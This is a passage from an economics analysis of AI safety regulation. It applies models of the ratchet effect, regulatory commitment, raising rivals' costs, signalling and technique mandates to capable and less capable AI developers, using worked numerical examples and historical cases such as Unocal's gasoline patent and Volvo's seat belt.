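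Economists call a policy time-inconsistent when the government wants to announce it but will not want to carry it out later. Kleit found this problem even when the government knew the firm's costs. The problem is worse when only the developer knows its costs, because the regulator can't tell whether the developer needs a looser standard or is pretending to.

A first standard of 3 has a similar weakness. The less capable developer only breaks even at that level, so it loses nothing by staying out for a period. If the regulator takes its absence as a sign of low capability and cuts the standard to 2, the developer will earn 5. But if only less capable developers stayed out, a capable developer that complied would reveal its capability and face a standard of 4. So capable developers would sometimes stay out as well.

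A regulator that could bind itself for both periods would remove any reason to wait. The research and the value to society over the two periods would then be:

| Binding standard | Capable developer's research | Less capable developer's research | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 + 4*p* |
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 4 + 9*p* |
| 4 | 16 | 0 (stays out) | 14*p* |

Only the capable developer does research under a binding standard of 4, but both developers do under a binding standard of 3. At *p* = 0.5, the binding standard of 3 is worth 8.5 to society and the binding standard of 4 is worth 7. A regulator that can't bind itself can still get 8.25 by starting at 2 and moving to 3, so commitment adds little to welfare in this case. It increases research more, from 13 units to 18 for the less capable developer and from 6.5 to 9 for the capable one.

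Commitment also has a drawback that the table doesn't show: the regulator can't act on what it learns. A regulator bound to level 3 could not raise the standard if a university published a cheap way to reach level 4, or lower it if someone discovered a new kind of attack that made level 3 unattainable. Either could easily happen in a field that changes as fast as AI. Commitment also may not always be needed. Puller finds that when firms compete, a regulator without it can sometimes induce more clean technology than a regulator with it.

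### Procedures that bind the regulator

A regulator's promise must rest on something that makes the standard hard to change. *Enforcing Time-Inconsistent Regulation* (Kleit, 1992) proposes administrative procedures for this purpose. In Kleit's model, these procedures commit an agency to "carrying out its bureaucratic mission", even when relenting would be better for society. The one-year limit on suspensions in the 1970 car law is one such procedure.

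In the example, a procedure that stopped the regulator from relaxing a standard of 4 would lead the capable developer to do 8 units of research in the first period instead of none, because it would gain nothing by staying out. The less capable developer would be worse off and would never do any research. Without the procedure, the regulator would have lowered the standard when *p* was below 0.8, and the less capable developer would have entered the market and done research in the second period.

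The ratchet effect calls for a limit on tightening, which a procedure against loosening does not provide. An earlier version of *The informational value of environmental taxes* (Ambec and Coria, 2020) describes something close to such a limit in Sweden's rules on nitrogen oxides from boilers. Regional authorities and environmental courts set a limit for each boiler in the plant's operating licence and usually revise it at least every ten years. A firm that does well soon after a revision might therefore keep the benefit for several years. But firms must also apply for a new licence when they make large changes, such as installing a new boiler, so a big investment can reopen the standard. An AI law that promised a fixed standard for five years but required a fresh licence for each new model could have the same problem.

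Ossokina and Swank regard direct regulation as itself a kind of commitment. In their model, a government wants firms to adopt an existing cleaner technology but doesn't know what adoption would cost each firm. If it offers a subsidy, it will want to start low to avoid overpaying firms with low costs, then raise the offer later to persuade the rest. Firms expect this and wait. If the government instead orders every firm to adopt the technology immediately, firms gain nothing by waiting, and the government has nothing left to revise.

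This solution is hard to use for forcing new technology. A government can order the immediate adoption of a device that is already on sale, but if no developer yet knows how to meet a standard, the deadline has to be some way off, and the regulator may change its mind before then. Ossokina and Swank's mandate also makes every firm adopt, including those with high costs, and their model doesn't let those firms leave the market.

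### Threatening to regulate

A government that can't credibly promise to enforce a strict standard may still be able to threaten one. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné give the example of Klaus Töpfer, a German environment minister, who threatened to make carmakers take back the 2 million cars scrapped in Germany each year. Carmakers, especially Volkswagen, hurried to set up systems for dismantling old cars. Töpfer first set a deadline of 1993, after which tougher rules would follow, but the government didn't keep to it.

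The model has one domestic firm in a small country, and a strict standard already exists abroad. In each period, the government either imposes the standard or waits. If it waits, the firm decides whether to spend money developing its own cleaner technology, which may fail. If the government acts before the firm is ready, the firm has to license foreign technology, and its own project ends. The government would most like the firm to be ready, but it prefers regulating an unprepared firm to never regulating.

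If the firm knows that the government will wait until the firm is ready, it can take as long as it likes. If the government instead plans to regulate on a fixed date, it will want to change its mind if the firm isn't ready by then. For some development costs, in equilibrium, the government regulates with a probability between zero and one in each period. The government is then indifferent between acting and waiting, so it has no reason to go back on its threat.

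A made-up example of the last stage of development shows which firms respond to the threat of regulation. Suppose a firm gains 10 if it finishes its technology and loses 10 if the government regulates first. Each period's work succeeds half the time, and both sides value a payoff one period later at 90 per cent of the same payoff now. The firm does the work without any threat if it costs less than 4.5 per period, and no threat can persuade the firm if it costs 9 or more. To make the work worthwhile, the government has to regulate with a probability of about 5 per cent in each period if the work costs 6, and about 26 per cent if it costs 8.

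How often the firm works depends on the government's payoffs from regulating. Suppose the government values regulating an unprepared firm at 5 and a prepared one at 10. In equilibrium, the firm works in about 22 per cent of periods. It has a 69 per cent chance of finishing before the government regulates if its cost is 6, but only a 24 per cent chance if its cost is 8. A less capable firm, whose cost is higher, is therefore much more likely to license someone else's technology.

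If the government values a prepared firm at 15 instead, the firm works only half as often. The government is more willing to wait, so less effort from the firm is enough to make the government hold off. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné conclude that governments that care too much, and too openly, about their own firms' competitiveness are "taken hostage". A government that says it wants a national AI champion to succeed might therefore get less safety research from that champion than a government that seems ready to regulate regardless.

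The threat also avoids the ratchet effect, at least in the version of the model where the firm must complete two stages. The government becomes less likely to regulate after the firm completes the first stage, so the firm benefits from showing progress. Doing so is safe because the final standard is set abroad and doesn't rise when the firm does well. If the regulator could also raise the final standard, the firm might again prefer to hide its progress.

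But the model assumes that the government knows the firm's costs, and private information would make the threat much harder to set. If the cost might be 6 or 8, a threat of 5 per cent won't get the higher-cost firm to work. A threat of 26 per cent is enough for either firm, but the government would then cut short the lower-cost firm's project about 41 per cent of the time, even though that firm would work in every period.

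The research this produces may also be mostly catching up, because the firm is a follower and a foreign technology that meets the standard already exists. The firm's own version might be cheaper or better, but the model doesn't require it to be. With a standard that nobody in the world can meet, the firm would have no solution to license if the government acted early, and would probably have to stop selling. That would make the threat more frightening to the firm but also harder for the government to carry out.

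### Starting with a looser standard

In the two-developer example, the regulator can't find out what a developer can do by letting it choose between different schedules of standards, because the less capable developer's research always costs twice as much as the capable one's. If the regulator offers a choice between level 2 in both periods and level 1 followed by level 3, both developers will choose the first. The regulator therefore needs something besides the standard to tell them apart.

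In Ambec and Coria's model, an authority other than the regulator taxes pollution. A firm saves the tax on every unit of pollution it removes, so a firm with low costs may clean up more than the standard requires. The regulator can work out that firm's costs from how much it cleans up. If a firm only meets the standard, the regulator learns that its costs are above a certain threshold but not how far above.

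A strict first standard would hide the differences in firms' costs, because even firms with fairly low costs would do no more than it required. So the regulator starts with a looser standard than it would choose if the standard were permanent. In the second period, it tightens the standard for everyone. A firm that revealed its costs gets the standard that is best for society given those costs, and the other firms get one based on their expected costs.

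Firms that look ahead will reveal less of what they can achieve, because they know that exceeding the standard leads to a stricter one. Suppose each of the two AI developers from earlier saves 2.8 in tax on harm for every level of safety it adds. (We ignore the option of giving up, because Ambec and Coria's firm always stays in business.) If they considered only the current period, the capable developer would want level 2.8, where a little more safety would cost as much as it saved, and the less capable developer would want level 1.4.

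If the first standard is 2, the capable developer gains 0.32 in the first period by going to 2.8 instead of stopping at 2, but the regulator then sets the second standard at 4. If the developer hides its ability by stopping at 2, the standard stays there and it can go to 2.8 in the second period instead of 4. This saves it 0.72, which is more than the 0.32 it gives up, so it hides. If the first standard is 1.5, the developer has to stop at 1.5 to pass for a less capable one, and so gives up more of the tax savings. Going to 2.8 in the first period then gains it 0.845, which is more than the 0.72 it loses later, so it reveals its ability.

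With the looser first standard, society loses 0.25 in the first period if the developer turns out to be less capable. If the developer is capable, society gains 1.28 in that period because the developer goes to 2.8 instead of stopping at 2, and the regulator can then set the right standard for it. With a first standard of 2, the capable developer would also reveal itself under a higher tax, if the tax saved it more than 3 per level. Ambec and Coria similarly find that a higher tax makes firms more likely to reveal their costs.

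Sweden has taxed nitrogen oxides from large boilers since 1992, while authorities still set separate limits for individual boilers. Ambec and Coria compare 741 boilers in the 2020 version of their paper. For boilers that paid the tax, the average limit fell 48 per cent, from 193 milligrams per megajoule of useful energy before 1992 to 101 afterwards. For boilers that never paid it, the average limit fell 31 per cent, from 165 to 114. The two groups had followed similar trends before the tax. In the later version, Ambec and Coria report that authorities also revised limits more often for firms paying the tax.

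This fits the idea that regulators learned from how firms responded to the tax, but it isn't conclusive. The tax applied to the larger boilers, and the authorities may have had other reasons to be stricter with them. They also loosened the limits for about a fifth of the taxed boilers, whereas in the model the regulator tightens the standard for every firm. The loosening could still reflect learning if some boilers turned out to be harder to clean up than the authorities had thought.

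An AI regulator would need some equivalent of the tax. Legal liability could work similarly if developers expected to pay for most of the harm they caused, and so could customers' willingness to pay more for safer models. Without either, a looser first standard would reduce safety for a while and the regulator would learn nothing, because the capable developer would do no more than the standard required.

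The firm in Ambec and Coria's main model also starts with fixed costs and can't lower them through research. They say the model could easily include investment in new technology if the investment were profitable for the firm, and that the standard might have to be stricter if it were not. A looser first standard is thus better at revealing a developer's existing capability than at making a less capable developer improve. In the example, lowering the first standard from 2 to 1.5 cuts the less capable developer's research in that period from 4 to 2.25. In return, the regulator can set the second standard at 2 without guessing, and the developer doesn't risk facing a standard that only a capable rival could afford to meet.

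Ambec and Coria add that the regulator would learn more if it could promise that a firm revealing low costs would face a stricter standard, but not as strict as the regulator would then like. In the AI example with a first standard of 2, the capable developer would reveal itself if the regulator promised to raise the standard only to 3.5, because the later loss would fall from 0.72 to about 0.25. But once the developer had shown what it could do, the regulator would want to set the standard at 4.

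## When does rivalry make developers show their safety progress instead of hiding it?

In the two-period example, a capable developer with no competitors hides what it can do. A developer with competitors may also want to raise their costs, which gives it a reason to show the regulator how capable it is.

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) analysed this motive for antitrust law. They compared it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors go out of business. Predatory pricing loses money immediately for profits that may never come, whereas a firm that raises its competitors' costs can profit immediately, even if nobody leaves the market, because competitors with higher costs produce less. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the firm that wants it almost nothing.

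Salop and Scheffman consider a dominant firm with small competitors. The dominant firm gains if the market price rises by more than its average cost does. How much the price rises depends on the competitors' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) and on how readily customers stop buying. Suppose a rule adds 6 to the competitors' marginal cost and two-thirds of that is passed on to customers. The price rises by 4, so the dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than 4 to its own average cost.

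Safety research raises an AI developer's average cost but not its marginal cost, because the developer pays for it once, however many customers it has. A strict standard may therefore do little to raise a rival's prices, but it can still drive the rival out of the market or keep a new one from entering. Other safety measures, such as a second model that screens the first one's output, add to the cost of every answer.

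Whirlpool, an appliance maker, seems to have had this motive. According to Puller, it invested heavily in more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules, and a vice-president of its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool was using regulation to gain an advantage. But a firm can want a stricter rule without having done any research. In the 1980s, Chrysler favoured a higher fuel-economy standard than General Motors and Ford did because it had already stopped making many of its large cars.

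In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Coate and Kleit accept the theory behind this motive but call its practical uses "extremely limited". They found that the facts of two well-known antitrust cases didn't fit it. Their doubts may apply less to regulation, since a single rule can raise every competitor's costs at once.

### Puller's model of rivalry

Puller combines this motive with the ratchet effect in a model of pollution regulation, which has four stages:

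1. The regulator announces a standard that every firm will have to meet.
2. Each firm chooses how much to innovate, which lowers its cost of complying.
3. The regulator sees the results and can raise or lower the standard.
4. The firms learn the final standard and compete for customers.

If the regulator can commit to the first standard, there is no third stage.

Call the standard *x*. Firm *i* has innovation Iᵢ, pollution-control technology Tᵢ, marginal cost cᵢ and profit πᵢ before it pays for research, which costs Rᵢ. If it has one rival, *j*, a little more innovation changes its total profit in five ways:

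| What happens | In symbols | Effect on firm *i* |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cost of complying falls | (∂πᵢ/∂cᵢ)(∂cᵢ/∂Tᵢ)(∂Tᵢ/∂Iᵢ) | Gain |
| The regulator raises the standard, which raises the rival's cost | (∂πᵢ/∂cⱼ)(∂cⱼ/∂x)(dx/dIᵢ) | Gain |
| The higher standard also raises its own cost (the ratchet effect) | (∂πᵢ/∂cᵢ)(∂cᵢ/∂x)(dx/dIᵢ) | Loss |
| The rival picks up part of the technology (spillover) | (∂πᵢ/∂cⱼ)(∂cⱼ/∂Tⱼ)(∂Tⱼ/∂Iᵢ) | Loss |
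| It spends more on research | −dRᵢ/dIᵢ | Loss |

The firm does best when the five terms add up to zero. If the regulator has committed to a standard, dx/dIᵢ is zero, so the second and third terms disappear. If the firm has no rival, the second and fourth terms disappear, and nothing offsets the ratchet effect.

In Puller's numerical examples, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price adjusts until everything sells (Cournot competition). Firm *i*'s profit is (1 − 2cᵢ + cⱼ)²/9, where cᵢ is its own marginal cost and cⱼ is its rival's. Its own cost affects its profit twice as much as its rival's does, so a stricter standard benefits the firm only if it raises the rival's marginal cost by more than twice as much as the firm's own.

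For example, each firm earns about 0.111 if neither has any costs. If a rule adds 0.1 to both firms' marginal costs, each earns 0.09. If it adds 0.1 to the first firm's marginal cost and 0.3 to the second's, the first earns about 0.134. If it adds 0.1 to the first firm's and 0.55 or more to the second's, the second can't sell anything, and the first earns about 0.203 as a monopolist.

Two equally capable firms therefore still have some reason to hold back, but the harm to the rival makes up for half of what each would lose through its own higher costs. Puller's results for one set of parameters show how much difference this makes:

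| Market | Can the regulator commit? | Final standard | Innovation by each firm | Share of the possible welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Yes | 0.90 | 0.12 | 98% |
| Monopoly | No | 0.77 | 0 | 83% |
| Two firms | Yes | 0.98 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms | No | 0.97 | 0.08 | 99% |

A standard of 0.90 removes 90 per cent of the harm from each unit sold. If the regulator can't commit to a standard, a monopolist does no research, because any innovation would lead the regulator to raise the standard. With two firms, neither can keep the standard low by holding back, because its rival could innovate and raise the costs of the firm that held back. Commitment makes almost no difference to welfare when there are two firms, though each still does about a fifth less research without it.

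These results assume that neither firm can copy the other. If 40 per cent of each firm's technology spills over to the other, innovation without commitment falls from 0.08 to 0.04, and at 80 per cent it falls to zero. A developer that wants to raise its rivals' costs therefore has to show the regulator that a method works while keeping rivals from using it for free.

A company can show its progress without letting rivals use it freely. In June 1991 the oil company Unocal gave California's air regulator research results suggesting that refiners could make cleaner gasoline fairly cheaply, but did not mention that it had applied for a patent six months earlier. In November the regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with important parts of the patent, and courts later ruled that Unocal could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. An AI developer could likewise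 publish convincing test results for a safety method while keeping the method secret or patenting it. The regulator would learn what is possible, but less capable developers would still have to find their own method or pay for a licence.

### When one firm is less capable

Puller also considers a firm whose rival finds it more expensive to comply, which makes the rival the less capable firm. The first firm's compliance-cost parameter stays at 0.25, while the rival's rises from 0.25 to 0.90.

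If the regulator can't commit, the outcome changes with the size of the gap:

- **Small gap.** The first firm has almost no reason to innovate more, because the regulator would lower the standard to keep the second firm competitive.
- **Larger gap (parameter between about 0.6 and 0.8).** The first firm innovates much more. The regulator responds with a very strict standard, and the second firm leaves the market.
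- **Very large gap.** The regulator decides that it is best not to regulate at all. Innovation in this model only lowers the cost of complying, so neither firm then has any reason to do it.

In the middle range, consumers do better despite the monopoly, and there is less pollution. A regulator that can't commit to a standard in advance can also get more research in this range than one that can. When the second firm's parameter is between about 0.55 and 0.75, the first firm innovates more if the standard isn't yet fixed, because each improvement makes the regulator more willing to set a standard that the second firm can't afford to meet.

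This extra research comes from the more capable firm, since a firm that expects to leave has no reason to do any. Rivalry can therefore increase an industry's total research while reducing the number of firms that do it.

The regulator's worry about competition is realistic. In 1998, when the US Department of Energy was setting efficiency standards for refrigerators, it worried that a standard based on what the more efficient firm could achieve might cause antitrust problems. An AI regulator might similarly refuse to set a standard that only one developer could meet. That would protect less capable developers but give the leading developer less reason to show that it could meet such a standard.

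Puller does not generalise from these examples, because the results depend on the equations and parameters he chose. He also assumes complete information, meaning that the regulator knows every firm's costs and sees all of its innovation. A firm can choose not to innovate, but it can't hide an innovation it has made. The model therefore explains how rivalry affects the incentive to do research, but not what happens when developers have private information about their capability.

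### Rivalry when the regulator can't see capability

Adding a rival to the two-period AI example brings private information back in. Suppose the rival is less capable, and each developer earns 9 before research costs while both are in the market. At a standard of 4, the rival leaves the market and the capable developer's revenue rises from 9 to *R*. As before, suppose the regulator sets the second standard at 4 if it learns that the first developer is capable.

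| Second standard if the capable developer hides | Its second-period profit if it hides | Its second-period profit if it reveals itself | It prefers to reveal itself if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 − 2 = 7 | *R* − 8 | *R* is above 15 |
| 3 | 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 | *R* − 8 | *R* is above 12.5 |

At the old price, *R* is 15 if the developer wins two-thirds of the rival's business and 12.5 if it wins about 39 per cent. The developer is more willing to reveal that it is capable when the regulator already suspects this, because hiding would then only get it a standard of 3.

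Once the capable developer reveals itself, its second-period research rises to 8, from either 2 or 4.5, and the rival's research falls to zero, from 4 or 9. If hiding would have led to a standard of 3, revealing reduces the two developers' total research, though the capable one reaches a higher level of safety.

The regulator may not want to set the standard at 4 if it takes the rival into account. If the rival's customers go without, the two developers together are worth 8 to society at a standard of 2, 8.5 at a standard of 3 and 7 at a standard of 4. The regulator would then set the standard at 3, and the capable developer would gain nothing by revealing its capability. If two-thirds of the rival's customers instead move to the capable developer at the old price, a standard of 4 is worth 17. But if the developer's extra revenue comes only from charging its existing customers more, a standard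 of 4 is still worth 7, because a higher price moves money from users to the developer. So the regulator needs to know where the extra revenue would come from, as well as how capable the developer is.

The thresholds of 15 and 12.5 also assume that revealing capability costs nothing. That is plausible if *R* is below 16, because a less capable developer would then lose money at level 4 even with the whole market to itself. It would gain nothing by falsely claiming to be capable, so the regulator could believe the claim. But if the regulator accepted only a model that had reached level 4 in the first period as proof, the proof would cost the capable developer another 6 in research, and the thresholds would rise to 21 and 18.5. Both are above 18, the two developers' combined earnings at the old price.

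*A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) examines costly proof in the case of pollution. Two firms know whether an existing cleaner technology is cheap or expensive to use, but the government doesn't. The first firm can always use the technology more cheaply than the second, and it would gain from a rule requiring it whether the technology is cheap or expensive. The government therefore can't take the first firm's word that the technology is cheap. The firm can instead offer proof by adopting the technology before any rule requires it.

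Suppose the first firm earns 10 in a period when both firms use the dirty technology. If it alone switches, it earns 7 if the cleaner technology is cheap and 3 if it is expensive. If a rule makes both firms switch, it earns 15 if the technology is cheap and 12 if it is expensive. With cheap technology, the firm gives up 3 in the first period by switching early and gains 5 in the second from the rule. With expensive technology, it would give up 7 to gain only 2. The firm therefore switches early only if the technology is cheap, so the government can infer from an early switch that it is.

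The signal is less reliable if the second period matters more. If that period counts four times as much as the first, a firm with expensive technology would gain 8 by misleading the government and lose 7 doing so, so it switches early some of the time. The government then responds to early switching with a rule only some of the time. Denicolò warns that firms may overcomply even when a stricter rule would be bad for society. An AI developer that exceeds the current standard and calls for a stricter one may be right that it can comply cheaply, but the regulator still has to check whether the stricter standard is worth its cost.

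In Denicolò's model, the second firm adopts the cleaner technology only when it has to, and it cannot credibly tell the government that the technology is expensive. The technology already exists in the model, so the model explains why a firm might reveal a method it has, but not why it would look for a new one.

DuPont, which made ozone-destroying chlorofluorocarbons, looked for substitutes and showed that it had them. Puller reports that the company spent more than $400 million developing them, supported the Montreal Protocol's limits and planned to start phasing out the old chemicals a year early. Smaller manufacturers were far behind. The head of the UN Environment Programme said of the negotiations, "It was all who was going to gain an edge over who," which is good evidence that the companies cared about their relative costs. But DuPont would have had a reason to support the limits even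 without rivals, because the limits created a market for its substitutes.

Other models give reasons to expect the opposite behaviour. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, model two firms that sell products of different quality. If the high-quality firm can commit to a quality level before the regulator acts, it induces the regulator to set a weaker standard, and society is worse off. They conclude that a long delay between a law and the rules that implement it can be dangerous. This is a problem for technology-forcing standards, which have to give firms time to do research.

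*Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* is about regulators that can treat firms differently when they enforce a rule. A firm that voluntarily does a lot for the environment may prevent new legislation, but if legislation passes anyway, regulators may demand more from that firm than from others. Those demands would raise its costs but not its rivals', so it has more reason to keep quiet about its progress.

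Some experimental evidence suggests that competition weakens the ratchet effect when information is private, but it comes from labour markets. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval found substantial ratchet effects without competition, and introducing competition nearly eliminated them. This result may not carry over to AI developers competing under a single regulator, because a worker whose employer demands too much can look for another employer, while a developer usually can't change regulators without leaving the market.

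### Rules that depend on how many firms can comply

The discussion so far has assumed that one capable developer is enough to make the regulator raise the standard. In practice, a regulator often looks at how much of the industry could comply. Wang, Cho and Scheller-Wolf (2021), in *Green Technology Development and Adoption*, model a stricter pollution rule that becomes more likely as more firms adopt a new technology voluntarily. When one firm adopts it, the others have more reason to adopt too because the rule is more likely, but less reason because the technology now brings a smaller marketing advantage.

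Wang and colleagues find that a rule that becomes more likely as firms adopt a new technology can encourage its development more effectively than a rule whose likelihood doesn't depend on adoption. One likely reason is that the first firm to develop the technology makes it more likely that its competitors will have to pay for it too. They also find that uncertainty about the technology's future value can promote its development.

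More aggressive regulation, meaning a higher chance of a stricter rule for a given level of adoption, leads more firms to adopt a technology once it exists. But when competition is intense, such regulation may discourage a firm from developing the technology.

Suppose one of five AI developers has a new safety method. Each of the others can adopt it now at a cost of 5, or wait and pay 10 if a stricter rule forces it to adopt in a hurry. If the chance of a rule equals the share of developers that already have the method, it is 20 per cent. Waiting then has an expected cost of only 2, so each of the others waits if it expects the rest to wait. If a more aggressive regulator raises the chance to 60 per cent, waiting has an expected cost of 6, so they all adopt immediately. The method spreads faster, but its developer loses its advantage at once. If it had foreseen this, it might not have paid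 for the research.

In Carnegie Mellon University's *Considering How Many Firms Can Meet Pollutant Standards Can Spur Green Tech* (2020), Xin Wang suggests that regulators should explicitly consider an industry's capability if its firms can easily catch up with a new technology. His co-author Soo-Haeng Cho warns against being too aggressive where competition is intense. Both pieces of advice apply if AI developers can quickly copy one another's safety methods and compete hard for customers. A regulator could then consider how many developers are able to comply when making its decision, but avoid tightening the rule as soon as the first one succeeds.

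Less capable developers have more influence under such a rule than in Puller's model, since each one that stays behind makes the stricter standard less likely. They could benefit if they all waited, but each would want to catch up if it expected the others to. The resulting research would mostly consist of adopting the first developer's method.

### A different standard for each firm

A regulator could instead hold a capable firm to a stricter standard than its less capable rival. *Inducing Innovation in the Environmental Technology of Oligopolistic Firms* (Innes and Bial, 2002) combines firm-specific pollution standards with an emissions tax. In the paper's model, taxes alone can't produce the best outcome. Puller notes that a tax reverses the two strategic effects, because innovation leads the regulator to lower the tax, which helps the innovator but also lowers its rivals' costs.

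In Innes and Bial's model, two firms invest in research and then compete on price, so the firm with lower costs wins all the customers. If only one firm's research succeeds, the regulator sets that firm the standard that is best for the new technology. It sets the other firm a looser standard, though still a stricter one than would be best if neither had succeeded. It also sets the pollution tax below the harm that an extra unit of pollution does.

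The loser's standard affects how much the winner earns. If the loser had to meet the same strict standard as the winner, the winner could earn more from an innovation than it is worth to society. For example, if an innovation worth 300 to society would bring the winner 500, the firms would do some research that costs more than it is worth to society. The regulator can bring the winner's reward down to 300 by loosening the loser's standard and adjusting the tax.

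The winner reports its success voluntarily, even though it then has to meet a stricter standard. If it understated its technology, it could lose the market to its rival, and it would earn less even if it won. In Ambec and Coria's model, by contrast, a firm that reveals low costs gets a stricter standard and no advantage over a competitor. Innes and Bial's scheme also requires verification of the technology that firms report. An AI regulator would therefore need to be able to test a safety method, not just read a developer's description of it.

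In Innes and Bial's model, the winner takes the whole market, so the looser standard doesn't keep the losing firm in business. Customers choose between AI models that differ in many ways, so a less capable AI developer might keep some of its customers and benefit more from a looser standard. But Innes and Bial's firms all have the same chance of success before they do their research, so the losing firm is unlucky rather than less capable. A developer that knew its research was less likely to succeed would probably invest less from the start.

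Firm-specific standards may also be hard to use when some developers are foreign. In his later model, Innes assumes a common standard for domestic and foreign firms because trade agreements require governments to treat them alike.

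## Does it matter whether the rule names a result or a technique?

Most of the rules discussed so far were performance standards, which leave the method to the developer. A technique mandate, which names the method, can save a less capable developer a lot of money. In the two-developer example, the research needed for level 4 costs the capable developer 8 and the less capable one 16, which is more than the 9 it earns, so it leaves the market. If a method that reaches level 4 already exists and the regulator requires everyone to use it, the less capable developer only has to install it. It then stays in the market with a model as safe as its rival's, but it does no research.

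The mandate also removes most of the reason to look for a better method. Suppose the named method costs 3 a year to run, and a developer could find another that gives the same protection for 1. Switching would save the developer 2 a year under a performance standard, but nothing under a strict technique mandate, because it would have to keep running the named method. The developer might still look for cheaper ways to run that method, but this is much narrower research.

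A regulator can soften the mandate by accepting any substitute that a developer proves to be at least as good. If the proof costs 3, the developer needs a year and a half of savings to pay for it, on top of whatever the research cost. A developer a quarter of the size would need six years for the proof alone, so the option to substitute is worth most to large developers.

Technique mandates are easier to check because it is usually simpler to tell whether a developer has adopted a method than whether its model is safe. They are also easier to comply with. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, notes that firms can be confident they comply once they implement a named design, whereas agencies don't always make clear what would satisfy a performance standard.

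### Who owns the technique

A regulator that names only existing techniques has nothing to require until somebody develops one. In the example, both developers would keep earning 9 without doing any safety research. If one developer found a way to reach level 4, the regulator would require it of both, so the developer would need some other reward for the discovery. The size of that reward depends on who controls the technique.

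The table shows what research would be worth to each developer, without subtracting its cost. "Before" refers to research on the technique that the regulator later names, and "after" refers to research once the mandate is in force.

| The technique is | Leader, before | Less capable developer, before | Leader, after | Less capable developer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freely published | Only a better reputation | Nothing, since it can copy | Lower running costs, if the regulator allows a substitute | Lower running costs, if the regulator allows a substitute |
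| Licensed by the leader for a fee | Up to 9 in fees | Up to 9 in fees avoided | Little, since a substitute would compete with its own licence | Up to 9 in fees avoided, if the regulator allows a substitute |
| Kept secret by the leader | Up to 9 from the rival's customers | 9, by staying in the market | Little, since its rival is already shut out | 9, by rediscovering the technique |
| Sold by an outside firm | Up to 9 in fees avoided | Up to 9 in fees avoided | Up to 9 in fees avoided, if the regulator allows a substitute | Up to 9 in fees avoided, if the regulator allows a substitute |

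The less capable developer would have to spend 16 to gain at most 9, so it does no research in any of these cases. A developer only slightly behind the leader, with research costs below 9, might do some research unless the technique were free.

The three-point seat belt is the usual example of a freely published technique. Arbel (2026) recounts in *Catalytic Regulation* that Volvo made it standard in 1959 and let competitors use the design. Three years earlier, Ford had sold seat belts as a $9 option in a safety campaign and gained no competitive advantage. Arbel argues that Volvo understood that customers cared about safety, and that the decision helped make Volvo one of the best-known car brands in the world.

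US law did not require seat belts in new cars until nine years after Volvo's decision, so a mandate is very unlikely to have been the company's main motive. But because the design was free, competitors could fit a three-point belt without inventing one. In the example, a leader would follow Volvo only if the boost to its reputation were worth more than 8. Ford's experience suggests that a developer can't count on a boost that large.

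Without such a boost, the spillover to its rivals may deter the leader. Lev-Aretz and Strandburg (2020) explain in *Regulation and Innovation* that a competitor who copies an invention can charge less than the inventor, because the competitor has no research costs to recover. Patents are meant to solve this problem by letting the inventor exclude competitors for a limited time or charge them for a licence.

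If the leader licenses its technique for a fee and has only one rival, it has to charge at least 8 to cover its research, which leaves the rival with at most 1. With four less capable rivals, a fee of 2 each would be enough, and each would keep 7. Licensing can therefore pay for the research without driving anyone out, if enough developers share the cost. But once the law requires the technique, the owner can charge each of them up to 9, because their only alternative is to leave the market.

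Unlike Volvo, Unocal kept its patent application from California's air regulator. The courts let it collect 5.75 cents a gallon, which would bring in $28.75 million on 500 million gallons. The regulator's standard overlapped with the patent even without naming Unocal's method, so a refiner had to pay, find a way around the patent, or risk being sued. A performance standard can work much like a technique mandate if one company owns the most practical way of meeting it.

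Unocal stood to gain far more from a rule than Volvo did, so a leader that can charge for its patents, as Unocal could, has more reason to do research that leads to a rule. Competitors would then have to pay license fees. A regulator could reduce those fees by making developers disclose their patents and pending applications, and by agreeing on a maximum fee before it adopts a standard. Arbel proposes mandatory licensing of AI safety techniques on "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory" terms at modest rates. In the example, a modest rate would pay for the leader's research only if several developers licensed the technique.

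A regulator might require every developer to run a monitor that reads a model's internal activity, when only the leader knows how to build one that works and keeps the method secret. The less capable developer would then have to rediscover the method at a cost of 16 or leave the market. If it left, the leader would need to win almost all of its customers, more than 8 of the 9 they are worth, to make the original research worthwhile.

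Lev-Aretz and Strandburg note that trade secret law lets others invent the same thing independently or work out how a product does it. Knowing that the method works might also make it cheaper to find. If the less capable developer's cost fell from 16 to 8, it would do the research and stay in the market. A technique mandate is most likely to induce research by a less capable developer in this case, but nearly all of that research would repeat the leader's work. The leader would also win no customers, and if it foresaw that, it would not have developed the method.

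### Outside suppliers and delays

An outside firm that sells a safety technique doesn't have to comply with the rule. It gains from a stricter rule because its customers then need the technique more, so it has no reason to hide its progress from the regulator. In the example, it could charge the two developers a total of up to 18.

*Lagged Regulation of Energy Industries* (Heyes, 1995) models this situation for pollution. A regulator must tighten its standard when a better technology appears, but it can commit in advance to a delay. A polluting firm and an outside engineering company both try to develop the technology, and each is more likely to succeed if it spends more. If only the outsider succeeds, it charges the firm everything the technology saves. If both succeed, the outsider earns nothing.

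Suppose the firm pays 4 to meet the current standard with its old technology and 2 with the new one. The stricter standard would cost 16 with the old technology and 8 with the new. With a delay of 0.5, the stricter standard applies for only the second half of the period, and with a delay of 1 it never applies.

| Delay | Firm's gain from success if the outsider fails | Firm's gain from success if the outsider also succeeds | Outsider's gain if it alone succeeds |
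|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 8 | 8 |
| Half the period | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| The whole period | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With no delay, the ratchet effect again leaves a firm that succeeds alone worse off, because the stricter standard raises its costs from 4 to 8. But if the outsider succeeds and the firm doesn't, the firm pays 16, so it may do research just to avoid depending on the outsider.

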